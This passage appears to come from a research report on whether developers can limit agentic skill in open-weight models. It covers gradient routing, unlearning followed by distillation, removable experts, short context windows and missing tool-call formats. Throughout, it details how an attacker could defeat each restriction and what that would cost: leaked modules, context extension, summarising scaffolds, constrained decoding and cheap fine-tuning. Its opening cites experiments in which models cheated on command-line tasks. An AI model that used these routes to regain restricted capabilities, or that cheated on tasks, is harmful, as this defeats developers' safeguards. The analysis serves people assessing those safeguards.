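Ward and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B on command-line trajectories. Half of the trajectories contained cheating, and they labelled only a fifth of those. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model trained with routing never did. The model cheated on about 30% of the tasks before this training, and on about 80% when trained without routing. Each method had only one training run.

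The experiment shows that routing can separate one behaviour from others within long trajectories. But Ward and colleagues deleted a narrow habit and kept the agent's skill, whereas a developer confining agency would have to delete the skill and keep everything else. They also warn that useful skills can end up in the neurons meant to be deleted. Their evidence for absorption was also weak. In small exploratory tests, the two sets of neurons did not specialise as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had found.

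### Copying a suppressed model into a fresh network

Distillation lets an attacker copy a model without its safeguard, but it can also help a developer who has already trained an ordinary model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suppress a skill in a model, then use distillation to copy the model without that skill.

Researchers first took a model trained on English and Korean and trained it further to match the outputs of a model trained without Korean. It matched them almost perfectly but relearned Korean quickly, because its weights still encoded the language. When a network with random starting weights was trained to match the same outputs, it learned Korean about as slowly as the model trained without Korean.

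In practice, no such clean model exists to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the skill with ordinary unlearning and distilled the result into a fresh network, which again made relearning much slower. To save computation, they also tried damaging the suppressed weights instead of discarding them:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to erase. Distillation then repairs the damaged network. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as perfect filtering did, for 60% to 80% of the computation of retraining and with labels on only 0.01% of the data.

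In one test, they removed a skill instead of a set of facts, taking multiplication and division out of a small model but keeping addition and subtraction. The best unlearning method left the model with 80% accuracy on the wanted operations and 1.3% on the others, so related skills can be separable when the examples are easy to label. The result was less impressive on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. The method slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, a trade-off that other methods roughly matched. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled on too little text, only 0.015% as much as the original pretraining.

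For an agentic skill, the developer would need a suppressed model that still gives good advice about errors but no longer acts competently on its own. The new network would learn whatever that advice reveals about what to do next.

### Experts that a developer can leave out

Parts of a model separate most cleanly when they are never trained together. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for organisations that want to contribute training data without sharing it. Each organisation freezes a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter public model and trains an additional "expert" on 50 billion tokens of its own data. A router then sends each token to a selection of the experts. The final model has 37 billion parameters, and anyone can leave out an expert without retraining the rest.

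Removing the news expert lowered the model's news-writing score but barely affected other tasks. Experts can also hold broad skills. In a version with experts for mathematics, code and educational text, the mathematics score rose from 8.1 to 50.7 and the coding score from 1.0 to 17.3.

But an expert can also develop skills that its training data isn't labeled for. When Shi and colleagues trained the public model further on mathematics alone, its coding score reached 18.1, close to the 22.4 it reached with code alone. Leaving out the code expert might therefore remove little coding ability if the mathematics expert stayed. Leaving out an agent expert could have the same problem, since a code expert might supply much of the same skill.

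The design also makes experts easy to replace, because it is meant to let outsiders train new ones for a public model. By the same arithmetic as before, training one on 50 billion tokens would cost less than $5,000.

### Could a developer confine agency this way?

The main advantage of routing over filtering for agentic skill is that it might handle the forum threads and terminal sessions a filter would miss. Training on labelled trajectories might build the skill in a removable block, which would then absorb much of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. Nobody appears to have tried this. If it worked, the block might also absorb the ability to explain an error message, which the released tool needs.

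Routing might also suit a skill that consists of many small tendencies, as Zhu and colleagues' results suggest agentic skill does. If training had put all these tendencies in added neurons, deleting the neurons would remove them together. For this to work, routing would have to continue through post-training, where models acquire much of their agentic skill. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning or RL would preserve the separation that GRAM creates in pretraining.

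Even with perfect separation, the attacker would start from a model that had never learned the skill, which is only a modest obstacle when suitable trajectories are freely available. The attacker could replace the missing module using a method from one of Roland and colleagues' comparisons. They trained a core without the four restricted subjects, froze it, and trained a small adapter for each subject. The adapters worked about as well as GRAM's built-in modules.

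If the removed module leaked, even that training would be unnecessary. Roland and colleagues found that turning a module back on fully restores the skill. Each module in their 800-million-parameter model has 49.2 million parameters, which fit in a file of about 98 megabytes at two bytes each. Anyone with that file could restore the skill in any downloaded copy of the public model. If the developer had trained two separate models instead, a thief would have to steal the entire private one, about sixteen times as much data.

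The developer could train the public core a little further after deleting the module, so that a leaked module would no longer work with it. But an attacker could probably get the module working again with far less training than it took to create.

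## Short context and missing tool interfaces as limits

A developer might leave a model's skills intact but restrict what an agent needs to use them, by releasing the model with a short context window (the number of tokens it can read at once) and no built-in format for calling tools. Neither restriction would trouble someone who asks short questions. An attacker can usually remove both with little effort or work around them, even though they look like structural obstacles to an agent.

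### How an agent fills its context

A model remembers nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to send it the whole record again at every turn. The length of the record at turn $t$ is

$$C_t = C_0 + \sum_{j<t} (o_j + r_j),$$

where $C_0$ is the length of the instructions, $o_j$ is what the model writes at turn $j$, and $r_j$ is the tool's reply.

*TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) applied this formula to 600 published software trajectories. The median attempt took 60 to 134 turns, depending on the model and scaffold. A typical tool reply was 118 to 286 tokens long, but the replies made up 66% to 74% of the record's growth. Huge build logs are rare, so records become long mainly because agents take many turns.

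The 71,000 successful software trajectories in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) contain about 3.5 billion tokens, or roughly 49,000 each. Trajectories in *TrajLong* (2026) average about 83,000 tokens for coding and 66,000 for web search, while those in the older *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) averaged only 18,600. Research trajectories can be longer than coding ones. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), which records agents developing scientific ideas, 1.5% of trajectories fit within 64,000 tokens and 29.7% exceed 128,000.

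A plain scaffold fails when the record of the agent's work outgrows the model's context window. *Can Coding Agents Migrate to Post-Quantum Cryptography?* (2025) reports that Qwen3.8 passed 36 of 40 attempts with a 128,000-token window and 4 of 40 with a 32,000-token window. With the smaller window, 21 attempts ended because the context overflowed. The other 19 ended after repeated replies that the scaffold couldn't read, sometimes because the model ran out of room before writing a command.

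### How position encoding sets the window

A language model's attention layers compare each token with the earlier ones, and the comparison has to take account of how far apart they are. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE). It splits the numbers that represent a token into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. At position $m$, pair $j$ turns by

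$$m\,\theta_j, \qquad \theta_j = 10000^{-2j/d},$$

where $d$ is how many numbers each attention head uses, which is 128 in LLaMA 7B. Because both tokens in a comparison rotate, the result depends only on the distance between them.

The first pair of dimensions completes a full rotation about every 6 tokens, while the last takes about 54,000. Training on texts of 4,096 tokens therefore covers only 7.5% of the last pair's rotation. At a distance of 32,768 tokens, that pair would be 60% of the way round, at an angle that never occurred in training.

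In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) fitted a curve to attention scores. The curve stayed between −1 and 1 over 2,048 positions but climbed above 8,000 beyond that range. Simply training on longer texts for more than 10,000 steps extended the usable window only from 2,048 tokens to 2,560.

Their solution squeezes the new positions into the old range. If the model was trained on $L$ positions and the attacker wants $L'$, position $m$ becomes

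$$m' = \frac{mL}{L'}.$$

To stretch a window of 4,096 tokens to 32,768, this divides every position by eight:

| Position in the text | Position the model receives |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.125 |
| 4,096 | 512 |
| 20,000 | 2,500 |
| 32,768 | 4,096 |

Every position now falls within the range the model saw in training, but neighbouring tokens are only an eighth of a step apart. A short fine-tuning run trains the model to handle these fractional positions.

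Dividing every angle equally also slows the fast pairs, which help the model tell neighbouring tokens apart. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier models stretched this way began to degrade at about eight times the original length. Its method leaves the fast pairs unchanged, divides the slow pairs' angles by the full factor, and blends the two treatments for the pairs in between.

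### What a longer window costs

Two later projects show how far an attacker could now extend a model's context. *From 128K to 4M* (Xu, Ping and colleagues, 2025) used a version of YaRN to give Llama-3.1-8B windows of one, two and four million tokens. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) removed the rotations and then briefly trained the model without them. A model can still infer token order because each token can attend only to itself and those before it.

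The token counts in the first two rows are estimates that assume every training example filled its full length.

| Project | Model | Window | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA | 2,048 → 32,768 | 1,000 steps, 4.2 billion tokens |
| Peng and colleagues | Llama 2 | 4,096 → 131,072 | 600 steps, 2.5 billion tokens |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 128,000 → 1 to 4 million | 1 billion tokens |
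| Gelberg and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 4,096 → no set limit | 20 billion tokens |

Xu and colleagues trained their one-million-token version in about five hours on 256 H100 processors, which would cost roughly $2,600 at $2 per processor-hour. The four-million-token version took 13 hours on the same processors, or about $6,700. Both models found a number hidden anywhere in texts of their full length. On five ordinary tests, the one-million-token model averaged 62.5% and the original 61.5%, so the longer window did no visible harm.

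Gelberg and colleagues' method uses more tokens but trains only on texts of the original length. By the same arithmetic as the earlier estimates, it would cost about $1,200. On three long-text tasks, the altered Llama 2 averaged 26.1, compared with 21.9 for the better of two ways of rescaling the rotations. The rescaled models weren't fine-tuned on long texts, though, so the comparison doesn't show that dropping the rotations beats a full YaRN run.

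A safeguard that made all training difficult would also hinder these context-window extensions, though Peng and colleagues report that one variant of YaRN more than doubles the window without training. When Gelberg and colleagues tested YaRN without fine-tuning, the model predicted text well but ignored almost everything outside its original window. An agent with this problem would write fluent commands but miss what it had learned at the start of the task.

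Many open models already have long context windows and need no extension. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, for example, has a window of 256,000 tokens. In *Open-SWE-Traces*, Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on trajectories of up to 131,072 tokens, ran it with a window twice that long, and reached 61.7% on SWE-bench Verified. A developer who wanted a short window would have to limit it deliberately, and would lose customers who need to ask about long documents.

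### The memory that remains

Extending the context window doesn't reduce the memory a long record takes up. For each token, every attention layer produces a key, which is compared with later tokens, and a value, which holds the information passed on to them. The computer stores both to avoid reprocessing the whole record at every turn. Kumar calculates that 98.6% of the tokens an agent reads could come from such a store.

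Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values, and each key or value is a list of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes},$$

or 128 KiB. A record of 131,072 tokens therefore takes 16 GiB, slightly more than the model's own weights. One million tokens would take about 128 GiB, which is more than a single 80-gigabyte H100 can hold.

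RL needs even more memory because it runs many attempts at once. If each of the 128 attempts in one of Song and colleagues' updates reached 32,768 tokens, their keys and values would fill 512 GiB on a model of this size. An attacker can run fewer attempts at a time, but the update then takes longer. Fine-tuning on long texts also needs extra memory, which is the main reason Chen and colleagues used 128 processors for their longest context windows.

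### Working within a short window

An attacker can avoid most of this expense by keeping the record short. By Kumar's proportions, a scaffold that shrank every tool reply to a twentieth of its length would cut an 83,000-token coding record to between 25,000 and 31,000 tokens. Most of what the scaffold drops may not matter. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) disputes the assumption that agents really use long context just because they call the model many times.

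Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MeM*, gave a coding agent a tool for summarising its own record. The agent picks a range of past steps, writes a summary that replaces them, and notes what remains to be done. These are the results for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified:

| Set-up | Window | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scaffold | 256,000 | 51.6% |
| Plain scaffold | 32,000 | 38.6% |
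| Summaries written by GPT-5.1 | 32,000 | 58.4% |
| Model trained to write its own summaries | 32,000 | 60.2% |

The agent did better in the short window with good summaries than in a window eight times as long without them. The method in the third row required no change to the weights, but it relied on a closed model to decide what to summarise. The training behind the last row also taught the model to repair software, so the summaries don't account for all of the improvement. This caveat matters even more for a 4-billion-parameter model, which rose from 5.2% to 43.4% in the short window. It had solved only 7.0% with a window of 128,000 tokens, so a short context window was not its main problem.

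Gao and colleagues also cut each training trajectory at the points where the agent had written a summary, so an attacker can do the agentic training inside a short window too. Managing the record matters much less when the window is longer. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared five levels of context management and found that agents behaved almost identically across all five with a 128,000-token window. Their behaviour differed when the window was too small for the task, as at 32,000 tokens.

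Summaries lose details, so a scaffold can also keep material in files outside the model's context for the model to look up. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) extends this idea. Its scaffold stores the entire input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the input's length and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code that inspects parts of the input, calls a language model on each part, and saves the answers in further variables. Only a short extract of the code's printed output goes back into the model's context.

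They compared these approaches on two tasks. In one, the model answers questions about 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens. The other has only 32,000 tokens of input, but the model must compare nearly every pair of entries. Both tasks are scored out of 100.

| Method | Documents, GPT-5 | Documents, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Pairs, GPT-5 | Pairs, Qwen3-Coder-480B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
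| Repeated summaries | 70.5 | 38.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Coding agent with the input in a file | 94.0 | 58.0 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Recursive calls, one level | 91.3 | 44.7 | 58.0 | 23.1 |

Keeping the documents in a file was enough for finding facts, but recursive calls improved results when the answer depended on almost all of the input. With GPT-5, the recursive method cost an average of $0.99 per question about the documents, less than the estimated $1.50 to $2.75 for having the cheaper GPT-5-mini read them all.

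These tasks involve long inputs, whereas the difficulty for an agent is carrying out a long series of actions. Each turn still adds to the main record, so a 32,000-token window has room for about 64 turns if the scaffold trims each one to 500 tokens. Those turns can cover a lot of work because the code in each can launch many further calls, but the experiment didn't include any task that required repairing a project over hundreds of steps.

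The recursive method also depends on the model's skill. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors, and allowing more levels of recursion lowered its score on some tasks. The much smaller Qwen3-8B struggled because it wasn't good enough at coding. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 1,000 trajectories from the larger model, which improved its scores by a median of 28% across four tasks. The training took 48 H100-hours and cost about $100.

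### Supplying a tool-call format

A tool-call format is an agreed way of writing an action so that a program can recognise and run it. The developer can leave examples of the format out of training, but the attacker's scaffold can define a new format in the prompt. *Small Models, Big Tasks* (2025) describes a typical prompt that contains a list of tools, the required format and three worked examples. Zhang and colleagues likewise used only instructions to introduce their recursive interface to existing models.

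Prompting is unreliable with some models. In the trajectories that Zhang and colleagues collected from Qwen3-Coder, the model misused the marker for a final answer in 16% of turns and the marker for returning a variable in another 13%. The researchers wrote a short program to correct the most common mistakes before training on the data.

Constrained decoding prevents badly formed calls altogether. Before the model chooses each token, the scaffold sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and scales up the rest:

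$$p'(y) = \frac{p(y)\,\mathbb{1}[y \in A]}{\sum_{z \in A} p(z)},$$

where $A$ is the set of tokens the format allows next. Suppose a model is about to answer in plain English and gives an opening bracket a probability of only 2%. If the format allows nothing else at that point, the probability becomes 100%. Anyone who runs the weights can do this without training. It would remove the badly formatted commands that were the main problem for Golubev and colleagues' untrained model, but it can't make the model choose the right tool.

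Fine-tuning can improve a model's choice of tools as well as the format of its calls. In *TinyAgent* (2024), LoRA training on 80,000 examples raised the success rate of a 1.1-billion-parameter model from 12.7% to 78.9%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 41.3% to 83.1%. These rates measure how often the models planned the right function calls on the project's own benchmark, so they may not carry over to unfamiliar tools.

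The computation needed to train a model to call functions is cheap. *GenesisFunc* (2026) reports about 30 minutes of fine-tuning on one A800 processor, followed by four hours of reinforcement learning on four A800s. Even at the H100 price of $2 per hour, that is about $33, excluding the cost of generating the data. *Small Models, Big Tasks* used 55,000 examples and a single workstation graphics card.

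A model that can choose the right function may still not be able to finish a task, and some models need the scaffold to supply more structure. When the harness study removed planning from its scaffold, the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron-3 typically stopped after 5 turns, and the share of its attempts that ended without any edit to the code rose from 27.8% to 68.6%. Two larger models worked longer than before and almost always made an edit. A missing interface therefore limits a weak model more, though ordinary software can supply it.

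### Limits that would take real retraining

Training a model only on single questions and answers gives almost no protection, because the scaffold can put the whole record into one long question, ask for the next action, run it, and repeat. Zhang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model this way, treating each turn as a separate example with the history as input and the next step as output.

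A very small context window would be more of a nuisance. In Kumar's data, the reply to an edit averages 787 tokens, because the editor returns the surrounding code. One such reply would leave little room in a 1,024-token window for the task, the list of tools and the next action. But that window would also be useless to a customer who wants to discuss a page of code. Small windows can also be extended, as Chen and colleagues did with LLaMA's, which started at only 2,048 tokens.

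Some older models learn a separate vector for each position, so a model built for 4,096 positions has no vector for the 4,097th. An attacker would have to add vectors and train them, or remove position information as Gelberg and colleagues did. They converted only models with rotary encoding, so the 20 billion tokens they used for Llama 2 only roughly indicate how much training a model with learned position vectors would need.

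Other designs restrict attention. With a sliding window, each layer attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. If 32 layers each cover 4,096 tokens, information can in principle travel about 131,000 tokens through the layers, but much of it may get lost. Gelberg and colleagues trained small models of several designs and asked them to find a named item in texts twice as long as those in training. A model that combined sliding windows with layers lacking position encoding found it 25.6% of the time. One that used ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, never did. Their own method reached 41.6%. None of these models had trained on longer texts, but an attacker could widen the sliding window in the software and fine-tune the model to use it, which would probably take far less compute than pretraining.

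The hardest model to extend is a recurrent one, which compresses all its input into a state of fixed size. It can process input of any length, but new material displaces old details. Enlarging the state changes the shape of the weight matrices, so the attacker would have to retrain much of the network or distil it into a different one. That could take more compute than any of the extensions above. The attacker could first try keeping the full record in files and having the scaffold give the model only the part it needs for the next step.
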